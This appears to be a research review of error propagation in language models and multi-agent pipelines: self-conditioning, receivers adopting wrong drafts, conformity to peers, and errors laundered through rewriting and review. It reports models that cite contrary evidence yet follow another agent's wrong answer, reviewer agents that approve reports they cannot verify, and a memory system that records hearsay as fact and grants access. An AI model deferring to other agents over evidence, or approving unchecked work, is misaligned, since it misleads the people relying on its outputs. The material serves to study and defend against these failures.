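A long history lowered accuracy even when every earlier answer in it was correct, but increasing model size fixed this problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history. Their accuracy still fell as the researchers added errors to the history.

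Thinking mode, in which the model reasons before each answer, removed the effect. Qwen3 models in this mode were just as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train these models to produce correct results rather than likely continuations. The models may also pay less attention to the history, since it no longer contains their earlier reasoning and their new reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Deleting old turns also helped ordinary models, which supports the second reason. Telling them to check their answers helped less reliably.

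Outside this artificial task, the effect varies. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on continuing a controller's dialogue, either from their own earlier replies or from the real controller's. With simple prompts, the source of the replies made no difference. With a very detailed prompt, performance collapsed when the models continued from their own replies and recovered when they continued from the controller's. One model answered "Roger" three times in a row and missed a handover that it made correctly when given the real history.

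An agent's wrong action also changes the world outside the text. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from invented histories with no outside environment. If an agent has deleted the wrong file, removing the mistake from its history won't restore the file, and the agent loses the record of what happened.

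One mistake doesn't always lead to more. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents recovered from an average of 71.9% of their errors in successful runs and 37.8% in unsuccessful ones. After recovering from one error, they recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of a different type. A past mistake may therefore be useful if the history also shows how the agent repaired it. These results are observational, though, and the rate for same-type errors may be higher just because some types are easier to repair.

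### Training text with few retractions

People usually publish finished answers without the mistakes they made along the way. Tsui checked training data for this pattern by counting words that can signal a correction, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on". The median count per example was zero in five ordinary collections of sample answers, but 30 and 170 in two large collections written by reasoning models. This is only a loose correlation, because reasoning examples tend to be much longer and a word like "However" doesn't always introduce a correction.

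Tsui then tested the explanation by training Llama-3.1-8B further on 5,306 reasoning examples. Its blind spot fell by 76.0% on average, and from 97.1% to 34.7% on the altered GSM8K problems. More than 98% of the examples came from non-mathematical sources, so the model hadn't simply learned more mathematics.

The experiment shows that such training can reduce the blind spot. It is weaker evidence that a lack of corrections caused the blind spot, because the examples could also have taught the model to write more before settling on an answer. The trained model still solved only 36.3% of the GSM8K problems in which its own output contained an error.

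For a second intervention concerning the speaker label, Tsui recorded the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B at the end of each error under both labels, and calculated the average difference between the two. Subtracting this difference while a model processed its own error led it to correct more such errors. A random change of the same size mostly had no effect. The difference calculated from one set of questions also worked on other sets, so it seems to represent the speaker's role in general.

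"Wait" barely changed the models' activity in this direction, but it led to many more corrections. Models therefore seem to have at least two ways to correct themselves, and Tsui's steering experiment explains only one.

### Text that makes similar text more likely

Language models learn by predicting what comes next, and a transcript full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this causes self-conditioning, in which a model's past errors lead to new ones. They demonstrated the effect by changing the history, but they didn't test why it happens.

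*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) describes a controlled experiment on repetition, a related problem. In one model's training data, one example in a thousand contained an endless loop. These examples were too rare to have a noticeable effect at the start of a text, but once the model had looped, the probability that it would loop again rose towards 100%. A model trained without those examples showed no such rise. A rare pattern in the training data can therefore become very likely once a model's own output starts to resemble it, though the experiment does not show whether errors spread in this way.

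*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) claims to prove why models overlook their own errors. It uses a matrix to describe how a small disturbance in a model's internal state changes as the model writes. The matrix's spectral radius, ρ, is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. If the matrix is applied repeatedly, disturbances die out when ρ is below 1 and can grow when it is above 1. According to the main theorem, models have this blind spot exactly when ρ ≥ 1.

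The proof doesn't establish this. In it, a user's error is a piece of text and the model's own error is a disturbance in its internal state, but a model reads both as text. Under a second theorem, a word such as "Wait" works only if its strength is greater than (1 − ρ) ÷ (1 + ρ), but the calculation in the proof requires it to be *less* than that. Petrova and Vejsiu then match Tsui's result for "Wait" by setting ρ to 0.95, a value at which their main theorem rules out a blind spot.

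They also misreport the average blind spot across four models as 64.5%, which is Tsui's average for 14 models. The rates they give for the four models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 35.7%. Their account is still a conjecture.

### Separate circuits for computing and checking

A model might also miss an error because it checks a result before it has worked out the right one. Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *The Validation Gap*, using four small models and additions of two single-digit numbers. Each prompt contained a worked solution, and the model had to complete a statement about whether the solution was valid.

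Each test pair consisted of a correct solution and a faulty one. Some faulty solutions contradicted themselves, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." Others repeated the error and gave 16 as the answer. Qwen-2.5-1.5B judged about 60% of pairs correctly when the faulty solution contradicted itself, but only 12% when it repeated the error. Yet all four models could do every one of the additions.

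The models mostly compared the two written numbers. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced this to a few attention heads in the lower and middle layers, which respond when the digits match. They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the correct sum from the model's internal activity. The probes could do this only in the higher layers, after the comparison had happened.

The probe evidence is only correlational, but two interventions support it. In the first, the researchers replaced the activity of six of the heads on a repeated error with the same heads' activity on a contradictory solution. The model then detected many more of the repeated errors. In the second, they copied activity from layer 22, where the correct sum was available, into layer 1. This raised Qwen's accuracy on repeated errors by around 81 percentage points.

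The finding fits Yee and colleagues' report that GPT-4 recovered least often when a wrong result appeared twice. It could also help explain why writing more is useful. Once a model has written "13", that number is part of the text, and even the lowest layers can compare it with the 16. But the solution was always in the prompt in these experiments, so they can't explain why a model misses more errors in its own output than in a user's message. Results from four small models doing simple sums also may not apply to larger ones.

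### Errors that are visible before the model writes them

Some errors exist inside the model before they appear in the text. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a small model similar to GPT-2 entirely on computer-generated word problems. Their probes showed that it worked out which quantities it would need before it wrote the first step. The probes could also predict some of its mistakes at that point. Such a mistake comes from a faulty plan rather than an unlucky choice of word, so a model that checks its answer against the same plan may find nothing wrong.

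This evidence is correlational. Ye and colleagues also couldn't look for the same signals in GPT-4, which made similar errors. A probe that predicts an error doesn't show that the model represents it as an error. The model may process a faulty plan just as it would a good one, even if researchers can tell the two apart.

To show that a model registers an error and acts on it, researchers would have to change the internal signal for the error and see the model's behaviour change too. Such attempts have had little success so far, including Jia and Mu's attempts to change Gemma's behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that a probe of the final layer predicted corrections no better than a simple baseline. Tsui's steering did change behaviour, but it altered the signal for who was speaking, not a signal that the text was wrong. A useful next experiment would put Bertolazzi and colleagues' sums once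 in the user's message and once in the model's own output, and test whether the same attention heads check them in both cases.

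## Wrong answers received from another model

Tsui found, as did Chen and colleagues, that a model is more likely to correct a mistake when it appears as someone else's than when it appears in the model's own text. This should help in a divided task, where a wrong subanswer usually comes from another worker. But a model that corrects many outside errors can still give up a correct answer after reading a wrong one. Gong and colleagues measured how often this happens in a study that included the database queries described earlier.

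### Two models and one handoff

In the study, an upstream model writes some reasoning and an answer. A downstream model, the receiver, reads this draft and gives the final answer. Gong and colleagues varied two things:

- **Evidence:** the receiver either gets the material it needs to answer, such as text passages or a description of the database, or it doesn't.
- **Message:** the receiver sees either the draft or a placeholder such as "N/A".

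In the yogurt tree, the evidence would be the number of yogurts Terry eats and the size of a pack, and the message would be node A's figure of 18.

The 750 questions came from five test sets: BIRD (writing database queries), HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA (multi-hop questions), and DROP (reading comprehension). In the main experiment, gpt-4o-mini wrote all the drafts, so the errors were its own, not planted. The receivers were gpt-4o-mini itself, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus, which makes 25 combinations of receiver and test set. Solvable items are again those the receiver could answer without a draft, here with the evidence provided.

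When receivers did not have the evidence, drafts raised their accuracy in all 25 combinations, by 11 to 76 percentage points. This is unsurprising, since they had little other information. The harder test is whether receivers can also use drafts well when they have the evidence.

### How often a draft replaces a correct answer

Across all combinations, when the receivers also had the draft, they got 297 of the 2,667 solvable items wrong (11.1%). The rate ranged from 1 of 67 (1.5%) for gpt-4o-mini on 2WikiMultihopQA to 24 of 75 (32%) for Kimi K2.6 on BIRD.

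Gong and colleagues describe 32% as the highest rate at which an incorrect message changes a correct answer. The true rate must be higher, because the 75 items include some with a correct draft. Wrong drafts accounted for 250 of the 279 losses in the 21 combinations where the researchers could check. In a separate run on HotpotQA, gpt-4o-mini lost 27% of the solvable items that had a wrong draft, compared with the 65% on BIRD mentioned earlier.

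The researchers examined 82 losses on HotpotQA and MuSiQue. In 77 of them (94%), the receiver's final answer matched the wrong answer in the draft. Some of these matches could be coincidences, since two models may make the same mistake independently, especially when both are gpt-4o-mini. The researchers therefore had to change the draft to test whether it caused the errors.

### Reversing the conclusion

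They had another model rewrite each draft to reach the opposite conclusion, while keeping its format and most of its references to the evidence. A correct draft became wrong and a wrong draft became correct. gpt-4o-mini's scores with the evidence were:

| Questions | No draft | Draft with a wrong answer | Draft with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, original draft right | 90.8 | 57.0 | 96.0 |
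| HotpotQA, original draft wrong | 57.4 | 37.0 | 66.7 |
| MuSiQue, original draft right | 68.2 | 50.9 | 90.3 |
| MuSiQue, original draft wrong | 11.0 | 8.0 | 50.2 |

The receiver's answers followed the draft's conclusion in both directions, even though the evidence stayed the same. This happened in all 11 combinations of receiver and test set that the researchers tried.

These rewrites also changed some of the reasoning. In a stricter version, the researchers altered only the final answer and at most one sentence stating it. They started with correct drafts and used only items that the receiver had already answered correctly from the evidence alone. On MuSiQue, the edit made gpt-4o-mini give a wrong answer to 12 of 48 items and DeepSeek-V3.2 to 13 of 51. On HotpotQA, the figures were 9 of 81 and 10 of 80. Kimi K2.6 changed 3 of 49 answers on MuSiQue and 2 of 83 on HotpotQA, too few to rule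 out chance.

On BIRD, the edit caused one error in 113 trials across the three receivers, even though natural wrong drafts did the most damage there. This may be because the edited drafts still contained a sound analysis, from which the receiver could rebuild the right query. The analysis in a natural wrong draft is often wrong too.

### Other explanations for the errors

Perhaps the receivers were deferring to a colleague. The researchers therefore gave them the same wrong HotpotQA drafts under different labels, using only items that each receiver could solve alone:

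| How the prompt presented the draft | gpt-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No draft | 1 of 64 wrong | 1 of 64 | 0 of 70 |
| From a teammate | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| From an unverified tool | 16 | 8 | 3 |
| No source given | 18 | 10 | 6 |
| From a teammate, but the evidence takes precedence | 16 | 7 | 4 |

Neither the label nor the instruction to put the evidence first made a detectable difference. Kimi K2.6 made so few errors that the test could have missed an effect for that model.

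Labels can matter in other settings. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 open models a wrong answer that seven other participants had all given. With no group labels, the models switched to it in 13.3% of trials. The rate fell to 4.2% when the prompt put the model in "Group Blue" and the others in "Group Green", and rose to 16.4% when everyone was in Group Blue. Membership of a rival group is a stronger cue than a label such as "teammate" or "tool", so the two results are compatible.

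The content of a wrong draft must account for most of the damage, even if any request to review an answer also causes some random changes. Gong and colleagues had both branches of an experiment carry out the same two-step review but showed the draft in only one. On HotpotQA items with a wrong draft, gpt-4o-mini answered 34 items correctly only without the draft and 5 only with it. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the counts were 9 and 0.

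Wrong drafts did just as much harm when the researchers had the receivers answer from the evidence before seeing the draft. This suggests that the receivers were not simply settling on the first answer they saw, and that they can abandon an answer they have already given.

Finally, some apparent errors could have been correct answers in an unexpected format. Scoring yes-or-no answers more leniently reduced the number of losses but didn't eliminate them.

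### Citing the right evidence and giving the wrong answer

Step-by-step reasoning, which makes the receiver go back to the evidence, worked well as a defence against errors that the researchers had injected. On HotpotQA, it cut DeepSeek-V3.2's override rate for these errors from 45% to 9%, and Kimi K2.6's from 15% to 1%. But it brought no significant improvement on HotpotQA against the upstream model's natural errors. Tests that use only injected errors may therefore make this defence look better than it is.

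Two annotators independently read 60 cases in which DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2.6 reasoned step by step and still gave up a correct answer for the wrong one in another model's draft. They agreed on 59 of the cases, and judged that in nearly all of them the model cited relevant evidence and then followed the draft.

In one case, DeepSeek-V3.2 had to decide whether Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter is the director from the United States. In the evidence, Wang was "Hong Kong-born" and Richter was born in Connecticut. DeepSeek-V3.2 cited both facts and remarked that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", but then also answered Wang "for consistency".

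In another example, the question was when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa. The passages described a league win in March 2005 and a cup win in December 2010. Without a draft, DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the 2010 date. When given a draft with the 2005 date, the model quoted the sentence about the league win and left out the cup match.

In the first case, the model identified the conflict but still followed the draft. In the second, the draft seems to have influenced which evidence the model used. The annotators couldn't consistently tell these two patterns apart, so the study doesn't show which is more common. The written reasoning may also leave out part of how the model reached its answer.

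### Why an extra message can't hurt an ideal reasoner

An ideal reasoner can't lose accuracy on average by receiving an extra message, because it is free to ignore it. Suppose it has evidence *e* and then receives a message *m*. Any rule for answering from *e* alone is still available, so the best rule that uses both must be at least as good:

best accuracy with *e* and *m* ≥ best accuracy with *e* alone

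Gong and colleagues take this principle, called free disposal, from the theory of the value of information. They define the value of a message, τ, as accuracy with the message minus accuracy without it. For an ideal reasoner, τ is never negative.

The principle concerns averages, so a single case of a wrong draft overriding a correct answer doesn't show bad reasoning. Suppose a receiver can solve 80 of 100 questions alone, and the drafts are right on 74 of those 80 and on 16 of the other 20. A receiver that always follows the draft loses 6 correct answers and gains 16, for a total of 90. If it can't tell which drafts are wrong, following all of them is a good policy despite the 6 losses. Evidence that wrong drafts lower accuracy isn't enough to show bad reasoning either, because a receiver can't pick out those drafts in advance.

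A negative average over all drafts, right and wrong, is much stronger evidence. With the evidence present, drafts significantly lowered the score in 13 of the 20 combinations outside DROP, and six of those drops remained significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. GLM-5 solved 58% of the BIRD items alone. The drafts were right on 39%, and after reading them GLM-5 solved only about 45%.

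The principle also assumes that the reasoner knows how reliable its sources are. GLM-5 could have lost accuracy because it overestimated the drafts' reliability, even if it could ignore them. The BIRD prompt included a warning that the draft might be wrong, and on HotpotQA an instruction to put the evidence first made no difference. The results therefore show that several receivers relied too much on drafts and that a simple warning didn't correct this. They don't show whether the receivers misjudged the drafts or couldn't disregard them.

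### When messages help

Averaged over the whole study, drafts made almost no difference to receivers that had the evidence. The mean effect was −0.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.1 to +3.3. This average hides large gains and losses:

| Receiver and test set | Solvable items lost | Unsolvable items gained | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, 2WikiMultihopQA | 1 of 67 | 29 of 53 | +21.8 |
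| gpt-4o-mini, BIRD | 12 of 58 | 14 of 92 | +1.3 |
| gpt-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 21 of 159 | 8 of 41 | −5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6, BIRD | 24 of 75 | 6 of 75 | −12.0 |

Drafts helped most when they were usually right and the receiver was often wrong on its own. On 2WikiMultihopQA, 104 of the 120 drafts were right, but the same model, acting as the receiver, solved only 67 of the items without a draft. The receiver's prompt may have been worse than the one used to write the drafts, so part of the gain may have come from making up for the worse prompt.

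A draft with a wrong answer can still help the model that receives it. Kimi K2.6's drafts for MuSiQue had 87 wrong answers, but those drafts raised the receiver's score by 10.5 points on average. They lowered it by 22.8 points on the 18 items the receiver could solve alone and raised it by 19.1 points on the other 69. In most cases where a wrong draft helped, Kimi's reasoning contained the correct answer, even though its final answer was different.

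In *Wrong but Useful*, Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a model each propose a solution. Another copy then read all five and gave a final answer. The researchers removed one proposal at a time and repeated the final step to measure how much each one changed the chance of a correct answer.

One problem asked for the largest possible reduction in the thickness of a metal slab passing between two rollers. With rollers of radius 225 mm and a contact angle of 10°, the answer is 225 × tan²(10°), or about 7.00 mm. Google's Gemma-4-31B was given five proposed solutions, all with wrong answers, though the one that answered 1.73 mm included the right formula. The model reached the correct answer in 13 of 40 attempts with all five proposals, and in none of 20 when the researchers removed the one with the right formula. When they instead removed a proposal that answered 39.67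 mm, the model was right in 19 of 20 attempts.

The researchers chose this example because its effects were so large. In the first round, 73 wrong proposals seemed to help Gemma. The researchers tested each again with 20 new attempts and confirmed 34, where at most 11 to 21 false confirmations were expected. The result depends heavily on one set of science problems. Without that set, they confirmed 19, fewer than the 23 that chance could produce under the most cautious estimate. There was little evidence of the effect in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

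Each model had to state its proposed answer before its reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. When Gemma reasoned first, the share of wrong proposals fell from 52.0% to 32.5% on questions it could normally solve. Some of the useful wrong messages may therefore be avoidable errors caused by the answer-first format. Yang and colleagues also found no practical way to tell in advance which wrong messages would help.

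### Removing wrong messages

Hiding a draft is a good idea only if the draft is likely to be wrong. Hiding wrong drafts raised the score by 10.9 points on BIRD, 6.7 on MuSiQue and 1.7 on 2WikiMultihopQA, but hiding correct ones lowered it by 20.7 to 25.4 points. Hiding every draft lowered the score on all three test sets, by 1.3, 7.7 and 21.8 points.

Gong and colleagues then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to look for wrong drafts, giving it the draft and the receiver's evidence. Its results on two test sets show how much depends on the number of errors there are to find:

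| | BIRD | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts flagged (hit rate) | 56 of 92 (61%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| Right drafts flagged (false alarm rate) | 5 of 58 (9%) | 13 of 104 (13%) |
| Score when the receiver sees every draft | 40.0% | 74.2% |
| Score when flagged drafts are hidden | 46.0% | 73.0% |

The two false alarm rates were similar, but wrong drafts were rare on 2WikiMultihopQA, so most of the drafts flagged there were right. The accuracy a detector needs for removing flagged drafts to help therefore depends on how often the upstream model is wrong.

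Keeping the draft and pointing out its error also helped. The receivers improved most when a note identified the actual conflict between the draft and the evidence. A general warning helped less, and a note about an invented conflict didn't help. Giving the flagged questions to a different model without the draft improved results more than hiding the draft from the same receiver, mainly because most of the replacement models were better at the task.

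A system can also check for errors after the receiver has answered. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a program to predict whether a receiver's answer was wrong. In 46 of 54 comparisons, it did better with the exchange between the two models than with the receiver's text alone. All the models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters.

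### Is it easier to mislead a model than to correct it?

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) claim that language models are easier to mislead than to correct. They had four small models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed each model the answers of six simulated peers and asked again. The peers gave answers such as "I go with (B)", without reasons. In one condition, all six peers gave the correct answer, and in another, all six gave the same wrong answer. In the mixed condition, three peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

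| Model | Correct answers abandoned: mixed peers → all wrong | Wrong answers corrected: mixed peers → all correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% → 95.5% | 55.6% → 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% → 79.6% | 44.0% → 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% → 61.3% | 24.4% → 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% → 18.4% | 3.2% → 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6% → 62.9% | 32.7% → 51.5% |

Compared with the mixed condition, unanimous wrong peers raised the rate of harmful changes by 47.3 percentage points, while unanimous correct peers raised the rate of helpful changes by 18.8. But the mixed condition already favors the correct answer, which has three votes while no other answer has more than one, so moving to unanimous correct peers is a smaller change than moving to unanimous wrong ones. The rates in the two unanimous conditions are much closer, at 62.9% and 51.5%. Qwen2.5-7B followed the group in nearly every case,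 whether the group was right or wrong.

Qu and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining gap. The questions that a model first gets wrong are probably harder for it, and a bare answer may create doubt without giving the model a reason to accept the correction. The results from Gong and colleagues fit the second explanation. Their drafts included reasoning, and outside DROP they corrected 202 of the 966 items that receivers failed alone (21%) and spoiled 274 of the 2,184 that receivers could solve (13%). This isn't a direct test, because the drafts were a natural mixture of right and wrong answers.

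Making a model less likely to change its answer also makes it less likely to accept a correct one. When Qu and colleagues asked models to reflect before finalising their answers, harmful changes fell from 63.9% to 41.2% when peers were unanimously wrong, but helpful changes also fell, from 52.7% to 33.4%, when peers were unanimously correct. The models mostly went back to their first answer. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports the same trade-off for instructions to resist the group. Reasoning avoided the trade-off only on questions whose answer the model could derive for itself.

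### Stronger receivers

More capable receivers were not consistently less likely to be misled by drafts. On both HotpotQA and BIRD, GLM-5 and Qwen3.6-Plus could solve more items alone than gpt-4o-mini. On HotpotQA, drafts led them to fail a smaller share of the items they could solve alone (5.7% and 8.3%, against 13.2% for gpt-4o-mini). On BIRD, the share was 16.7% for Qwen3.6-Plus and 20.7% for gpt-4o-mini, but 26.4% for GLM-5.

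Gong and colleagues also tested OpenAI's gpt-5.4 as a receiver on HotpotQA. Natural wrong drafts overrode 15% of its correct answers, rising to 32% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, though the increase wasn't statistically significant. In 87% of its override cases on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, gpt-5.4 wrote no real reasoning despite that request. The experiment therefore shows little about what happens when a strong model reasons at length about a draft.

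Soffer and colleagues found a clearer benefit from reasoning. It halved the rate at which their 12 models adopted a wrong answer given by seven unlabelled peers, from 13.3% to 6.7%. Models also conformed less on tasks they were better at solving.

A stronger upstream model helps by making fewer mistakes for the receiver to copy. On HotpotQA, 84.5% of gpt-5.4's drafts were right, compared with 50% of gpt-4o-mini's. With gpt-5.4's drafts, the receiver lost fewer correct answers, but wrong drafts could still override its answers.

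The researchers measured all these override rates under favourable conditions, giving the receivers exactly the passages or database descriptions they needed. A deployed system may retrieve incomplete or wrong material, which would make it harder for the receiver to check a draft. The questions also had short answers that a program could score, and nearly all the experiments involved a single handoff. In a pilot with three models in a row and only 30 questions, the last model attributed its answer to the upstream message in 7 of 16 cases.

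## How later rewriting hides an error

Most of the experiments so far stopped one handoff after the error. In a longer pipeline, later workers use the wrong subanswer in a calculation, describe the result in prose and then approve the description. After each step, a reader needs more information to find the original mistake.

*The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) gives an example with four language models that write a report on Boeing. The true cost of goods sold is $63.1 billion, but the first model returns $71.2 billion.

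| Worker | What it writes | What a reader needs to find the error |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The cost of goods sold was $71.2 billion | One line of the company's filing |
| Analyst | Costs rose 8.3% in a year | The costs for both years |
| Writer | Costs rose 8.3% to $71.2 billion because of supply chain disruption | The filing, and evidence about what caused the change |
| Reviewer | The analysis is well structured and the reasoning is sound | The report, and everything needed to check it |

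A reader can't work out the two costs from the percentage alone, since many pairs of costs differ by 8.3%. Singh and Pawar don't give the previous year's cost, but a rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies it was about $65.7 billion. The true cost was 4% lower than that, so the Writer is explaining a rise that never happened. The explanation can mislead even a careful reader, who may look up the supply chain disruption and find that it was real.

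The Reviewer has no filings and can only check whether the report is internally consistent, which it is. In this example, rewriting does not destroy the information needed to verify the original claim, although Singh and Pawar say that rewriting does. The Writer's sentence still contains the $71.2 billion, so anyone with the filing could catch the error. If the Writer had kept only the percentage, a reader would have had to work out which two figures to look up.

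### Detection across four stages

Singh and Pawar ran a pipeline with these four roles on 140 questions about real company filings, using GPT-4o-mini for every role. They planted 346 wrong numbers in the Researcher's output, changing amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. (The Boeing figure is off by only 12.8%, so it may be an illustration rather than one of the tested errors.)

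They then checked each worker's output in two ways. A GPT-4o judge looked for suspicious claims without seeing the correct answers, and a simple program compared the numbers with the correct answers and with the Researcher's original text.

| Output checked | GPT-4o judge | Program | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
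| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection fell most when the Analyst turned the figures into calculations, and hardly changed at the Reviewer's stage.

Singh and Pawar claim that every error was detectable in the Researcher's output, but the 97.7% in their table means that both methods missed 8 of the 346 errors there. Their data support the weaker claim that no error escaped both methods at all four stages. In at least 30 cases, one of the methods found an error at a later stage after both had missed it earlier, so the loss of detectability wasn't always permanent.

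A drop in detection also doesn't show that an error is hidden, because a later worker may have left it out. In a second pipeline, which used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Singh and Pawar tracked whether each wrong number was still in the text. Without checks, 96.8% of the wrong numbers were in the Researcher's output, 65.9% in the Writer's and 60.7% in the final report. Some of the missing errors had gone completely, while others may still have affected a percentage or a conclusion. The study doesn't distinguish these cases, so the 23.7% of errors that neither method found at the end of the first pipeline may include some that were no longer there.

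Singh and Pawar also report no false alarm rate for the judge or the four other models they tested on the Researcher's output. Those four models' detection rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama-3-70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. All four caught wrong percentages more often than wrong dollar amounts, which can be far off and still look plausible.

### Checks at each handoff or at the end

Singh and Pawar tested the Gemini pipeline with no checks, with a check after the Reviewer, and with a check after each of the first three workers. Each check was a program that compared numbers with reference values. When a check after one of the first three workers found an error, it added a correction for the next worker.

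| | No check | Check at the end | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 26 of 140 | 28 of 140 | 96 of 140 |

The paper concludes that the timing of a check matters more than the method. However, the check at the end couldn't correct anything, because it ran after the last worker had finished and nobody revised the report afterwards. The small difference between 60.7% and 58.4% must therefore come from variation between runs. The experiment compares checks that lead to corrections with one that doesn't, so it can't isolate the effect of timing.

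A fairer test would send the finished report back to a worker with the same kind of correction. In the GPT-4o-mini pipeline, the program still found 67.1% of the errors in the final text, so a late correction might have removed many of them. An early correction would still have an advantage, because a late one must also repair every percentage and explanation that depends on the wrong figure.

Catching an error didn't always lead to a correct figure, even at a handoff. In 87 of 266 cases, the next worker removed the wrong number but didn't insert the right one, which left a gap in the report.

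Matching text to count surviving errors can also overcount them, because a report that says the $71.2 billion figure is wrong still contains it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), as its title indicates, found a similar problem with an automatic judge, which penalised agents for reporting other agents' mistakes.

### Why the escape rates don't multiply

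Singh and Pawar also propose a formula for the share of errors that survive. They call the share that a check misses its escape rate, and multiply the rates of the three checks:

survival = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

This works only if the checks miss errors independently, so that an error missed after the Researcher is no harder than any other to catch after the Analyst. Their results show that this isn't true:

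- The check after the Researcher caught about 261 of the 346 errors and missed 85.
- If the misses were independent, the two later checks should have caught about 48 of those 85.
- They actually caught about 5.

The three checks together missed 23.1% of the errors, more than twice the predicted share. One likely reason is that the checks used the same method. If the program can't recognise a number because of its units or format, running it again may not help.

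Singh and Pawar instead compare their 10.6% with the 16.2% of errors that survived in the final reports. This comparison makes the formula look more accurate than it is, because wrong numbers can also disappear without any check catching them.

*Maat* (2026) points out that pipeline workers who reuse upstream results don't fail independently. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) warns that its results on where to place checks may not hold when failures are correlated.

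The 89.3% escape rate for the check after the Writer is also misleading, because Singh and Pawar calculated it as a share of all 346 planted errors, including those that earlier checks had removed. It therefore doesn't show that nearly 90% of errors can't be recovered once they are in prose, as they conclude. Only about 85 of the wrong numbers were still in the Writer's text, and the check flagged 37 errors. If all 37 were among those 85, the check caught about 44% of them.

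The same calculation gives 78% for the check after the Researcher and 74% for the check after the Analyst. Detection therefore got worse in the Writer's prose, but by much less than the escape rates suggest. Part of the decline may also come from selection, since the earlier checks had already missed many of the remaining errors.

### Losing the source and the doubt

Rewriting can also remove the reasons to doubt a claim. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that is told "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". Its memory system records as fact that Alice became an administrator on August 3, 2026. A later step reads this record and gives Alice access she was never meant to have.

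Kwon built a program that compares a rewritten text with its source and looks for such losses. It also flags conclusions that are missing their supporting numbers, like the Analyst's 8.3%. Losses of this kind made up 55% of the faulty memories from conversations containing hearsay, but only 7% of those from business email.

Decisions can lose their uncertainty in the same way. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, point out that a worker may choose between two options confidently or almost at random and pass on the same instruction in both cases, so the next worker can't tell how confident the choice was.

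In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) tested whether passing on the source helps. They had five small models, one after another, rewrite claims that the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted. They told the models to write a "verified" summary but gave them nothing to verify it with.

When the same model did all five rewrites, 62.7% of the claims kept their original meaning. With five different models, only 31.3% did, and 20.7% contradicted the original claim. The share of statements with no support in the original rose from 6% after the first of these models to 59% after the last.

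Cao and Dou then attached to each claim a record of its source, evidence and history, and of whether anything supported it. With these records, about 96% of the claims kept their meaning in both arrangements. In the mixed chain, the first three models made no measurable change, so they may have copied the text. The record makes an unsupported claim easier to trace, but the experiment doesn't show whether a worker would rely on the claim less because of it.

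Rewriting sometimes reduces errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had up to three models revise an answer in turn. Each model could see the original request and all the earlier answers, unlike the workers in Singh and Pawar's pipeline. In the three-model chains, a score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the lower score didn't mean that the text was more accurate.

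### How long errors take to surface

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied errors that nobody had planted. They collected 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems and had Claude read each one in full. Claude recorded the step where the error began and the step where the symptom appeared, which was either the system's faulty final output or the end of the run.

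In the 88 runs with numbered steps, the median distance between the two was 5.5 steps, and the longest was 126. Errors usually began early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The distance varied with the kind of error:

| Origin of the error | Runs | Median steps to the symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact or result | 25 | 5 |
| Wrong decision | 35 | 6 |
| Misread or ignored observation | 10 | 8.5 |

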